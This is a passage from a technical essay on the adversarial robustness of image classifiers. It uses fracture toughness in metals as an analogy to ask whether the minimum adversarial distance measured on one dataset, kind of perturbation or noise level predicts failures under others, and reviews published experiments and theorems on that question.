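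To see whether real images behave similarly, Ding and colleagues altered whole datasets in ways that left the pictures recognisable, then trained new networks on each version. They smoothed MNIST by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping the brighter of the old and new values, which gives the white strokes grey edges. They also made a version with every value rounded to black or white. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

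x̂ = ½ + ½ sign(2x − 1) |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. At p = 8 a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, while at p = 1 values move towards mid-grey. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks on unperturbed images and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, with ℓ∞ perturbation limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Version | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
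|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed, filter size 5 | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed, filter size 8 | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |

From p = 1 to p = 16, ordinary accuracy varied by little more than 2 points, while robust accuracy more than doubled. The attack used only 10 steps on CIFAR-10, so a stronger one would probably lower the robust accuracies, but the attack was the same for all versions.

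Saturation may raise robust accuracy partly because it increases contrast, which makes the same ε smaller relative to the differences between images. A tester could correct for this by dividing by the inter-class distance. Ding and colleagues made an equivalent correction by reducing the contrast of the original and the black-and-white MNIST until the average inter-class distance in each matched that of a smoothed version. Robust accuracy still rose with saturation, from 91.3 per cent for the smoothed version to 94.6 for the original and 98.6 for black and white.

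They also tested whether the limits of the permitted pixel range affect robustness. A pixel that is already black can only become brighter, which leaves the attacker less room. But letting the attack go outside the range lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points on black-and-white MNIST and by at most 0.3 points on the other versions.

Gamma correction, a common way to adjust exposure, raises every pixel value to a fixed power. It left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, but robust accuracy varied widely. Two laboratories that use the same training recipe but adjust their cameras differently could therefore get different robustness.

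Ding and colleagues retrained the network for each version of the data, so they compared different networks. In the analogy with metals, this is closer to changing the alloy than to changing the specimen.

### One network on new data

Other researchers keep the network fixed and change the test images. Their results suggest that the ranking of networks carries over to new images better than the values do. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, found a clear positive correlation between networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and their robust accuracy on shifted versions of it, such as images with common corruptions or images from another source.

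Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on images from several domains and tested them on a domain absent from training. Robustness carried over to the new domain, whether measured by attacks or by certificates. But how well it carried over was only weakly related to the domains' visual similarity, as measured by FID, a standard score for comparing collections of images. Without a way to predict the loss of robustness, a tester cannot correct for it as engineers correct toughness for temperature.

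The conditions in which a model is used can also lower its robustness. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated media on images put through the kinds of processing that sharing platforms apply, and found that tests on clean images substantially overestimated robustness.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested object detectors and models that locate objects from a text description against adversarial patches, which are patterns placed in a scene to mislead a model. When the tests moved to driving images from Waymo, the attacks became more successful against some models and less successful against others. The kind of failure also changed. InternVL3-2B had missed the object entirely in 56.7 per cent of cases, but did so in only 4.6 per cent on the Waymo images. Its total failure rate fell much less, because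 it more often reported the object in the wrong place or picked out something else. The patches had been designed for other images, so the experiment tests how well the attack transfers as well as how well the robustness does.

### Why a few errors could put every input near a boundary

A mathematical argument called concentration of measure suggests that small distances may be unavoidable for some data. The argument is easiest to follow on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions.

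The squares of the n coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. For n = 500 this is 0.045, and about 95 per cent of the surface lies in a narrow band around the equator, at heights between −0.09 and 0.09, whichever direction is north.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of the surface. According to a theorem from geometry, these errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around one pole. But so little of the surface is near the pole that a cap containing 1 per cent of it must reach down to a height of 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10 above the equator. A typical point, near the equator, is then only about 0.10 from an error.

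Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, express this as a limit on the average distance d to the nearest error for a classifier with error rate μ:

d ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. In 500 dimensions an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Reducing the errors ten-thousandfold therefore only doubles the distance.

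"Adversarial Spheres" tested the limit with networks trained to tell a sphere of radius 1 from one of radius 1.3. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, although the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The formula would allow an average distance of 0.23 at an error rate of one in 10 million, so this network's errors were somewhat closer than they had to be.

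Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs, from one with a single hidden layer to an eight-layer network with 29 million weights. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the limit for that rate. So on this dataset, the error rate predicts the distance almost regardless of architecture. A network can avoid the limit only by making no errors, which the simplest design achieved with unlimited training data because it could represent the correct boundary exactly.

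Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do not need to assume any errors. If the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to some class, the rest covers at least half. The points within ε of the rest then make up at least

1 − √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. For n = 500 and ε = 0.1 this is about 95 per cent, so at most 5 per cent of the sphere can be both in the class and safe. The inputs of the class might still crowd into that 5 per cent. The guarantee therefore weakens in proportion to how densely they are packed, compared with an even spread.

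For images, whose pixel values fill a cube instead of a sphere, the corresponding ℓ2 result is that the safe share of a class is at most

U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, with 1 for an even spread. Real images are very far from evenly spread. If a class of CIFAR-10-sized images used only half of the range of each pixel value, U would be at least 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. The usual limit is 0.5. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a very large U is a way out.

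*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a related objection. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its surface, but natural images might all be near the centre, in which case the argument would not apply to them.

High dimension alone does not make the minimum adversarial distance small. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the ℓ2 distance at which every classifier must fail on a given share of images. The ℓ2 length of the images also doubles, so the relative distance stays the same. The robustness curves of adversarially trained networks stretched as predicted. Networks for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, were far more vulnerable than networks for MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 values. Shafahi and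 colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images, which vary in more ways within each class.

### What real datasets allow

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, measured how much of the vulnerability of real classifiers can be explained by concentration. They looked for a region that contains a given share of the images, such as 1 per cent, and gains as few more as possible when it expands by ε in every direction. If a classifier were wrong exactly in that region, perturbations of size up to ε could make it fail only on images in the expanded region. For ℓ∞ perturbations, they enclosed dense groups of images in boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. The table compares the best regions they found with adversarially trained or similarly robust networks.

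| Data and limit | Errors without perturbation: network, region | Failures under attack: network, region |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.20%, 1.35% | 10.70%, 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.00%, 1.08% | 20.00%, 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.70%, 14.22% | 52.96%, 29.21% |

Concentration could explain about three quarters of the failures on MNIST under ℓ∞, just over half of those on CIFAR-10, and about a tenth of those on MNIST under ℓ2. Apart from sampling error, the figures for the regions can only overstate the effect of concentration, because a better search might find a region that expands less. Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar result for MNIST. They constructed an error region that contained 1 per cent of images and whose average ℓ2 distance from an image was 6.59. For an ordinary network with 0.7 per cent errors, the average distance was only 1.3.

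Mahloujifar and colleagues do not claim that any training method could produce a network whose errors form a region with so few neighbours. Later progress supports their results, however. At the same limit, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues failed on half as many CIFAR-10 images as the one in the table. Further improvement may be possible, since one of the regions with about 6 per cent errors expanded to only 18 per cent.

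### The spread within one dataset

The distances of different inputs on Gilmer's spheres cluster so tightly that their average is nearly the ε at which half the inputs fail. One number then describes the whole robustness curve, just as one K_IC value describes an alloy. Adversarially trained MNIST networks come fairly close to this, since Shafahi and colleagues found that they change abruptly from robust to vulnerable around a critical ε. The distances on CIFAR-10 spread much more widely, as Risse and colleagues showed with the robustness curve of an adversarially trained network.

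The spread also depends on the type of change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes tests on 100 correctly classified images under shear, which slants the picture. A verifier proved the network robust on 76 of the images at shear size 0.1 but on only 4 at 0.2. The verifier stopped after 20 minutes per image, so the network may also have been robust on some of the other 96.

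The order of datasets by "toughness" can depend on whether the average distance is adjusted for input size, and neither convention is wrong. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) divides the ℓ2 length by the square root of the number of input values, and reports an average distance of 0.089 for a small MNIST network and 0.0107 for a large ImageNet one. By this measure the MNIST network is eight times as robust. Without the division, the distances are about 2.5 and 4.7, if both use the same pixel scale, and the ImageNet network is more robust.

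### When the true class changes first

The minimum adversarial distance indicates a weakness only if the correct class stays the same up to that distance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define a second distance for each input, ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that makes people assign the input to another class. A network that keeps its decision after such a change is wrong, although it counts as robust in an ordinary robustness test. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call the changed input an invariance adversarial example.

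To make MNIST digits that people would assign to a new class, they took a digit and looked for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then changed the first digit to look as much like the second as the limit allowed. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent agreed on the same new class.

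| Limit | Successful, automatic | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A version that limited the number of changed pixels succeeded on 55 per cent of digits, with an average of 26 of the 784 pixels changed.

These results qualify the earlier conclusion that 0.3 is a reasonable limit for MNIST. The closest pair in the dataset is 0.88 apart, but a dataset contains only a small sample of the images people can recognise. MNIST digits are centred and upright, with strong contrast. A faint or displaced digit of another class can be much closer. Inter-class distances within a dataset therefore overestimate how large a perturbation a network could withstand while still classifying images correctly.

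Networks trained to be robust do worse on these images. An ordinary network's labels matched people's new labels on 7 of the 21 images that the automatic method had successfully changed within the 0.3 limit, while those of a network adversarially trained for that limit matched on none. The sample is small, but when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks for different limits, agreement with people fell as the limit rose.

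The clearest case is a network proven to classify at least 87 per cent of MNIST test images correctly under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, it agreed with the original labels 96 per cent of the time, but with people who saw the altered digits only 63 per cent of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no perturbation within the limit changes the correct label.

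Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such a network does well on ordinary test images because it relies on features that hold in the dataset but not in general. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to the digit 8 and remains one under large ℓ∞ perturbations. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

A better measure of distance would help, but finding one that always agrees with people is provably as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure, any image would be closer to images of its own class than to images of other classes, so a program could classify it perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled image.

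### Is there a range in which the value settles?

In metals, toughness stops falling once the specimen is thick enough, and a formula gives the required thickness. The closest parallel for networks is the number of test images. For a fixed network, a fixed ε and images from one source, robust accuracy settles as the sample grows, and its standard error is easy to calculate. When robust accuracy is near 50 per cent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 random images and 0.5 with 10,000. This is why Ngnawé and colleagues could estimate the result for a whole test set from 500 images.

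A larger sample from one source gives no information about another source. For that, a tester would need a property of the data that corresponds to specimen thickness in fracture testing, and a rule for how the minimum perturbation distance changes with it. Such a rule exists for resolution, but only for images enlarged by repeating pixels. Inter-class distance gives an upper limit, but most networks are far below it, and it did not explain some of the differences in Ding's experiments. Visual similarity did not predict how well robustness carried over to new domains. The scaling theorems that relate robustness to a network's size do not provide the rule either, because they too make assumptions about how the data are distributed.

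Invariance examples are another reason to have people check validity, as Bartoldson and colleagues proposed. A measured distance should count only if it is smaller than ε*(x). Unlike the required size of a metal specimen, ε*(x) is not given by a formula.

For inputs, the distance therefore meets the second requirement only within a single source of data. The distance varies widely between images from one source, but its distribution is stable and can be estimated from a modest sample. Across sources, the ranking of networks seems to change less than the distances themselves. An engineer can use a toughness measured on one plate for a wing of the same alloy, but a network's robustness curve on CIFAR-10 cannot be used to calculate its robustness on photographs from another camera.

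## Whether robustness transfers between kinds of perturbation

The third requirement was that a test under one kind of load predicts failure under another. Fracture mechanics nearly meets it, because every load on a crack is a mixture of only three modes and engineers have approximate rules for such mixtures.

A network could meet the same standard without a single value for all kinds of perturbation. A tester could report a separate minimum adversarial distance for each kind, provided that the list of kinds was short and a known rule covered mixtures. It would also help if the distance for one kind could be calculated from the distance for another.

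### Training against one kind and testing on five

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test of transfer. Kang and colleagues used 32 attacks of five kinds (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, JPEG and elastic), with six or seven sizes of each. The JPEG attack converts the image into the frequency patterns that the JPEG format stores, and limits the largest change to any of them. The elastic attack slightly warps the picture by moving pixels along a smooth field. They adversarially trained one ResNet-50 network against each attack, using 100 ImageNet classes, and tested every network against all 32.

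Robustness to elastic attacks, which warp the image, transferred badly. Training against them with a maximum shift of 4 pixels or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that size but lowered accuracy against all other kinds of attack. Training against ℓ2 perturbations transferred better than training against ℓ∞ perturbations. At every size for which ℓ∞ training was useful, the ℓ2 networks did slightly worse against ℓ∞ attacks and better against everything else.

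Such comparisons are difficult because a shift of 4 pixels and a brightness change of 4 steps have no common unit. Kang and colleagues therefore chose a range of sizes for each kind, from one at which a network trained against the attack lost almost no accuracy to one at which such a network lost a lot or the images might confuse people. They drew only conclusions that would still hold if any of the size scales were stretched or compressed. They were not confident that their search found the most damaging warps, so the networks may be less robust to warping than they appear. This doubt does not affect the finding that elastic training lowered accuracy against the other four kinds.

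### Partial transfer, and a possible rule

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) is a larger study of 48 networks that adds three attacks: artificial fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. A network's score against each kind of attack is its total accuracy over six attack sizes, as a percentage of the best total achieved by networks trained against that attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as those networks. The last column below is the mean score for six kinds of attack that none of the networks listed had trained against: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. Training sizes are in steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

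| Training | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Mean score on six unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, size 4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, size 8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, size 16 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, size 32 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, size 1,200 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, size 2,400 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, size 4,800 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Some robustness transfers. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 4 tripled the mean score on kinds of attack not used in training. But the ℓ∞ score predicts that mean poorly. As the training perturbation size increases from 4 to 16, the ℓ∞ score rises by 17 points while the mean on unseen kinds falls by almost 5.

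The ℓ2 score predicts the mean on unseen kinds of perturbation much better. Multiplying the score by 0.57 gives that mean to within 1.2 points for 10 of the 13 networks in the full set. The estimate is 3 to 8 points too low for the other three, which are the ordinary network and the two trained against the largest ℓ∞ perturbations.

This is the best evidence for a conversion rule in these experiments, but the factor of 0.57 comes from the same networks it describes, which all share one architecture and one set of images. The factor also predicts only the average over the six kinds of perturbation. One of these, ℓ1, is closely related to ℓ2, and a network can reach the same average with very different scores on the other five.

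### Why resisting one kind can mean failing another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist two kinds of perturbation at once. In their model, an input belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. A single strong feature, x₀, equals the class with probability p₀ and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other d features is weak and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for class +1 and −η for class −1, where η = α/√d.

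Suppose p₀ is 0.95, d is 10,000 and α is 2, so that η is 0.02. A single weak feature predicts the class barely better than chance. For class +1, however, the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7 per cent of the time. The table compares a classifier that uses only x₀ with one that uses only this sum.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under ℓ∞, ε = 0.04 | Correct under ℓ1, ε = 2 |
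|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which changes a mean of 0.02 to −0.02, but it can hardly change x₀. The ℓ1 attacker can use its whole budget of 2 to change x₀ from +1 to −1, but it can move the sum by only 2 out of a typical 200.

A classifier that combines both kinds of feature does no better. If the ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 0.04 from every weak feature of a class +1 input, the weak features have a mean of −0.02, and x₀ is still +1 with probability 0.95. If the ℓ1 attacker reverses x₀ in a class −1 input, the weak features also have a mean of −0.02, and x₀ is also +1 with probability 0.95. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, although their correct answers differ. The same argument works with the classes exchanged. For every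 classifier, the error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, which is the total for a classifier that always answers +1.

The conflict depends on the sizes of the perturbations. If the ℓ∞ limit is 0.01 instead of 0.04, the sum keeps a mean of 100 under the ℓ∞ attack, and its sign is right 84 per cent of the time. The sum still resists the ℓ1 attack.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ perturbations and small image rotations or shifts. If the image can move by up to 3 pixels in each direction, x₀ can land in any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores those positions must rely on the weak features, which the ℓ∞ attacker controls, while one that relies on x₀ may fail when the image moves. The average error over the two attacks is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as the number of positions grows.

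The theorems rule out a universal rule for converting robustness in one norm to robustness in another. In the example, the two classifiers are about equally accurate without an attack, but the one that is robust in ℓ∞ fails in ℓ1. The theorems do not prove that real networks must face the same conflict because, as Tramèr and Boneh point out, these data are much simpler than photographs.

### A rule for mixtures

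An attacker can also apply two kinds of perturbation to the same image. Tramèr and Boneh consider an attacker who uses a fraction β of the size limit for one kind and 1 − β of the limit for the other. For a linear classifier and two ℓp norms, they prove that this attacker does no better than one who picks the more effective kind for each input.

The reason gives a rule for mixtures. For a linear classifier, a perturbation whose ℓp size is a can cover at most a fraction a/Δ_p of the way to the boundary, where Δ_p is the minimum distance in that norm. The worst mixture of an ℓp perturbation of size a and an ℓq perturbation of size b therefore changes the decision when

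a/Δ_p + b/Δ_q = 1

For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, the minimum adversarial distance is 2 in ℓ2 and 1.43 in ℓ∞. Perturbations of half those sizes, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.71 in ℓ∞, can each lower the score by 5, so applying both brings it to 0, the decision boundary.

This is the closest counterpart to the mixed-mode formula for cracks, except that the sizes add directly rather than as squares. It should also hold approximately for a deep network whose scores are nearly linear over the range of permitted perturbations. The CIFAR-10 networks in the same study behaved this way, since mixtures of ℓp perturbations fooled them no more often than the more effective kind did alone.

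The rule fails when one of the perturbations moves pixels instead of changing their values. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for linear classifiers in the data model, mixing ℓ∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts gives a stronger attack than either kind alone, and found the same in networks trained on real images. Even where the rule works, the tester must measure both distances before using it.

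### Perturbations that nobody trained for

The study of unforeseen attacks later grew into a benchmark, which Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) describe in a rewritten version of the paper that keeps its title and original date. The benchmark contains 19 attacks outside the ℓp family, 18 of them new. Each attack tunes a set of numbers, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, to try to fool the network. The benchmark score is the average accuracy under eight of these attacks at medium strength. The eight are JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor, a wood-grain pattern, coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope), colour glitches and uneven pixelation. The table gives percentages of ImageNet images classified correctly.

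| Network and training | No attack | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Mean of eight | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 at 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
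| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 | 4.0 |

The last network fails on every image under a small ℓ∞ attack, yet its average over the eight unseen attacks is nearly twice that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Extrapolating from ℓ∞ robustness would therefore rank the two networks in the wrong order. The comparison is imperfect because the ConvNeXt network is larger and was trained on more images, but a conversion rule would have to work across such differences.

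The two ConvNeXt networks have similar averages, but the adversarially trained one withstands JPEG and snow attacks far better, while the ordinary one withstands warping and coloured polygons better. An average of 20 per cent therefore gives little information about how a network will do against any particular attack.

The table also weakens the case for ℓ2 training. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 has a better average than the ℓ∞-trained one (13.9 against 10.0), but only because of the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained model averages 10.2 and the ℓ∞-trained model averages 10.4.

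Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks covered three ℓp norms, colour shifts, two kinds of warping, two JPEG attacks and attacks limited by LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance. For each of the 180 attacks, they scored a network's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against that exact attack. The highest average score was 67.8. When each network was scored only on the attack that hurt it most, the highest score was 3.3, and all 16 networks were less accurate than random guessing.

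The worst-case score is a severe standard because one failure out of 180 determines it, but dividing by the specialist's accuracy corrects for attacks that are hard for any network to resist. Warping was generally the hardest to resist, and no network scored above 38.5 on the elastic attack. In further experiments with networks trained against LPIPS-limited attacks, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. The elastic attack caused the decline. The trade-off that appeared in 2019 between warping and other perturbations therefore also appears with a different dataset and training method.

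### Training against several kinds at once

If robustness does not transfer far enough, a developer can train against every kind of perturbation that matters. Tramèr and Boneh tried training on the most damaging perturbation of any kind for each image, and training on all kinds equally. The resulting networks usually made 5 to 10 per cent more errors under each attack than networks trained for that attack alone. The result was much worse on MNIST with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. The network seemed robust at first because training had led it to mask its gradients, but attacks that do not need gradients cut its accuracy to 52 per cent.

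Training against several kinds of perturbation brings only a small advantage against the other kinds. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the network with the best average score, 67.8, had trained against all three ℓp norms with additional images. A network trained only against ℓ2 perturbations, with a million synthetic images, scored 65.4. Without additional images, the three-norm method scored 63.5.

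Researchers usually evaluate such training by union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all the attacks tested. As *S2O* (2026) notes, union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under the worst single norm. It also depends on the limit the tester sets for each norm, and there is no agreed way to match limits across norms. *S2O* reports results for two sets of limits. Both include an ℓ1 limit of 12, but the ℓ∞ limit is 2/255 in one and 8/255 in the other.

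The same uncertainty affects a figure in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026). Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, all trained for ℓ∞, and found that their accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower in their worst norm, which was always ℓ1, than in ℓ∞. But the size of this drop depends on the choice of ℓ1 limit, which ranged from 1 to 10 in these tests. The abstract also gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, while the results section gives that gap as 11.2 points. The direction of the effect agrees with the other studies, but the 23.5-point figure is weak evidence of its size.

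*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a network in which some layers have four versions, suited to unperturbed images and to the three norms. A small component called a router chooses a version for each input. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. Perturbations are limited to 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-100, and to 75, 2 and 4/255 for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

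| Images | No attack | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 58.3 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 19.7 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 54.3 | 42.0 | 39.7 |

The best earlier method in the same tests had union accuracies of 15.9 and 37.5 per cent.

These union accuracies are close to the ℓ∞ accuracies. Of the images that survived the ℓ∞ attack, 92 per cent in CIFAR-100 and 94 per cent in ImageNet-100 also survived the other two attacks. If survival in one norm were unrelated to survival in the others, only about 2 per cent of CIFAR-100 images would have survived all three. Within one network trained for all three norms, an image that is hard to attack in one norm is usually hard to attack in the others. This transfer is useful for identifying fragile images, but it does not give their minimum perturbation distances.

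The union accuracies are probably too high, however. Zhang and Wang also built an ℓ∞ attack that steers the router towards the ℓ1 specialist while fooling that specialist. Under this attack, accuracy was 14.6 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 38.2 per cent on ImageNet-100. If the attack had the same size limits as the standard ℓ∞ test, the true union accuracy cannot be higher than these figures, and the new method would no longer clearly beat the earlier one on CIFAR-100.

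### Networks that take the perturbation size as an input

Robustness transfers imperfectly even between sizes of the same kind of perturbation. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of several ℓ∞ limits. The network trained at 1/255 classified 86.8 per cent of images correctly at that limit but only 20.5 per cent at 8/255. The one trained at 8/255 classified 43.1 per cent correctly at 8/255 and 80.3 per cent at 1/255, which is 6.5 points less than the network trained for that limit.

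Hou and Liu then trained a single network that takes the limit as an additional input and uses it to rescale its internal values. With 4.6 per cent more weights than an ordinary ResNet-18, it reached 87.5 per cent at 1/255 and 45.2 per cent at 8/255, slightly better than both specialists. But on Tiny-ImageNet, with a larger network, it reached 21.8 per cent at 8/255, while the specialist reached 39.6 per cent.

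In such a network, an image's minimum adversarial distance depends on the setting of the additional input, because each setting gives a different decision boundary. The figures above assume that the input is set to match the attack. With the input set to zero and an attack of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 11.7 per cent. A user who does not know the size of an attack could leave the input at 8/255, which gives each image a single distance but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by about 6 points. The input represents the size of an ℓ∞ perturbation, and the image experiments do not extend it to other kinds of perturbation.

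### Is there a short list of basic kinds?

The three modes of fracture cover every direction in which the faces of a crack can move relative to each other, so engineers know the list is complete. Image perturbations are not limited in this way, because an attacker can change each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image separately. Dai and colleagues describe the set of attacks that leave an image's class visibly unchanged as infinite, and Kaufmann and colleagues chose their eight attacks for diversity and effectiveness. Neither group derived its list of attacks from a principle that would show the list is complete.

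The local rule for converting between norms extends to every kind of very small perturbation. The slopes w determine the effect of any such change, and the kind of perturbation only limits the directions in which the attacker can move. *TaFD* (2026) uses this approach to analyse why training against colour changes and ℓp perturbations together can do harm. It compares how steeply the network's error rises along the directions that a colour change can take with the steepest rise in any direction.

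The same approach shows why one distance cannot replace another. The two linear classifiers with w = (3, 4) and w′ = (5, 0) both have a score of 10 and an ℓ2 distance of 2. If a perturbation can only raise one input value while lowering the other by the same amount, each unit of its length changes the first classifier's score by 0.71 and the second's by 3.54. The distances for this kind of perturbation are therefore 14.1 and 2.8. The tester needs w itself to calculate them, and in a deep network w changes from image to image.

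A short list could still be found by experiment. Researchers could score many networks against many kinds of perturbation and check whether a few of the scores predict the rest. The close relation between the ℓ2 score and the average on unseen kinds suggests that a single factor might explain much of the variation among adversarially trained networks. The opposite weaknesses of the two ConvNeXt networks suggest that at least one more factor would be needed. The list would hold only for the kinds of perturbation and networks tested, so a new attack could require another entry, whereas no new way of loading a part can add a fourth fracture mode.

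## Whether the distance predicts failures it was not measured on

An engineer who knows K_IC can calculate, without breaking a part, the crack length at which it will break. Similarly, one would measure the minimum adversarial distance on some inputs and use it to calculate how often the network will fail under untested conditions. Researchers have compared distances and related quantities with errors under random noise, on photographs from new sources and on ordinary test images. The relation with errors under random noise is by far the strongest.

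### Random noise

For a linear classifier, the distance fully determines how often noise causes an error. Suppose an input is at ℓ2 distance d from the boundary, and noise adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The input crosses the boundary when this part exceeds d, so the error rate is

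μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of the standard normal curve below t. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the same relation solved for the distance:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If a network misclassifies 1 per cent of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the nearest error should be at a distance of 0.1 × 2.326 ≈ 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ√n for n pixel values, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. For the larger image, a typical noisy copy is about 170 times as far from the original as the nearest error is.

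With d = 0.23, the relation also predicts error rates at other noise levels, about 12 per cent at σ = 0.2 and about two in a million at σ = 0.05. The same formula, with p_A = 1 − μ, gives the certified radius in randomized smoothing. For the network itself, the formula is only an approximation, which holds if the boundary is nearly flat.

To test the approximation, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which each test image had an error rate of 1 per cent, then searched for the nearest error. They did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained ordinarily and some on noisy images. Most images were close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with distances larger than its tolerance of noise implied. Predicting this network's noise errors from the distance would therefore underestimate them.

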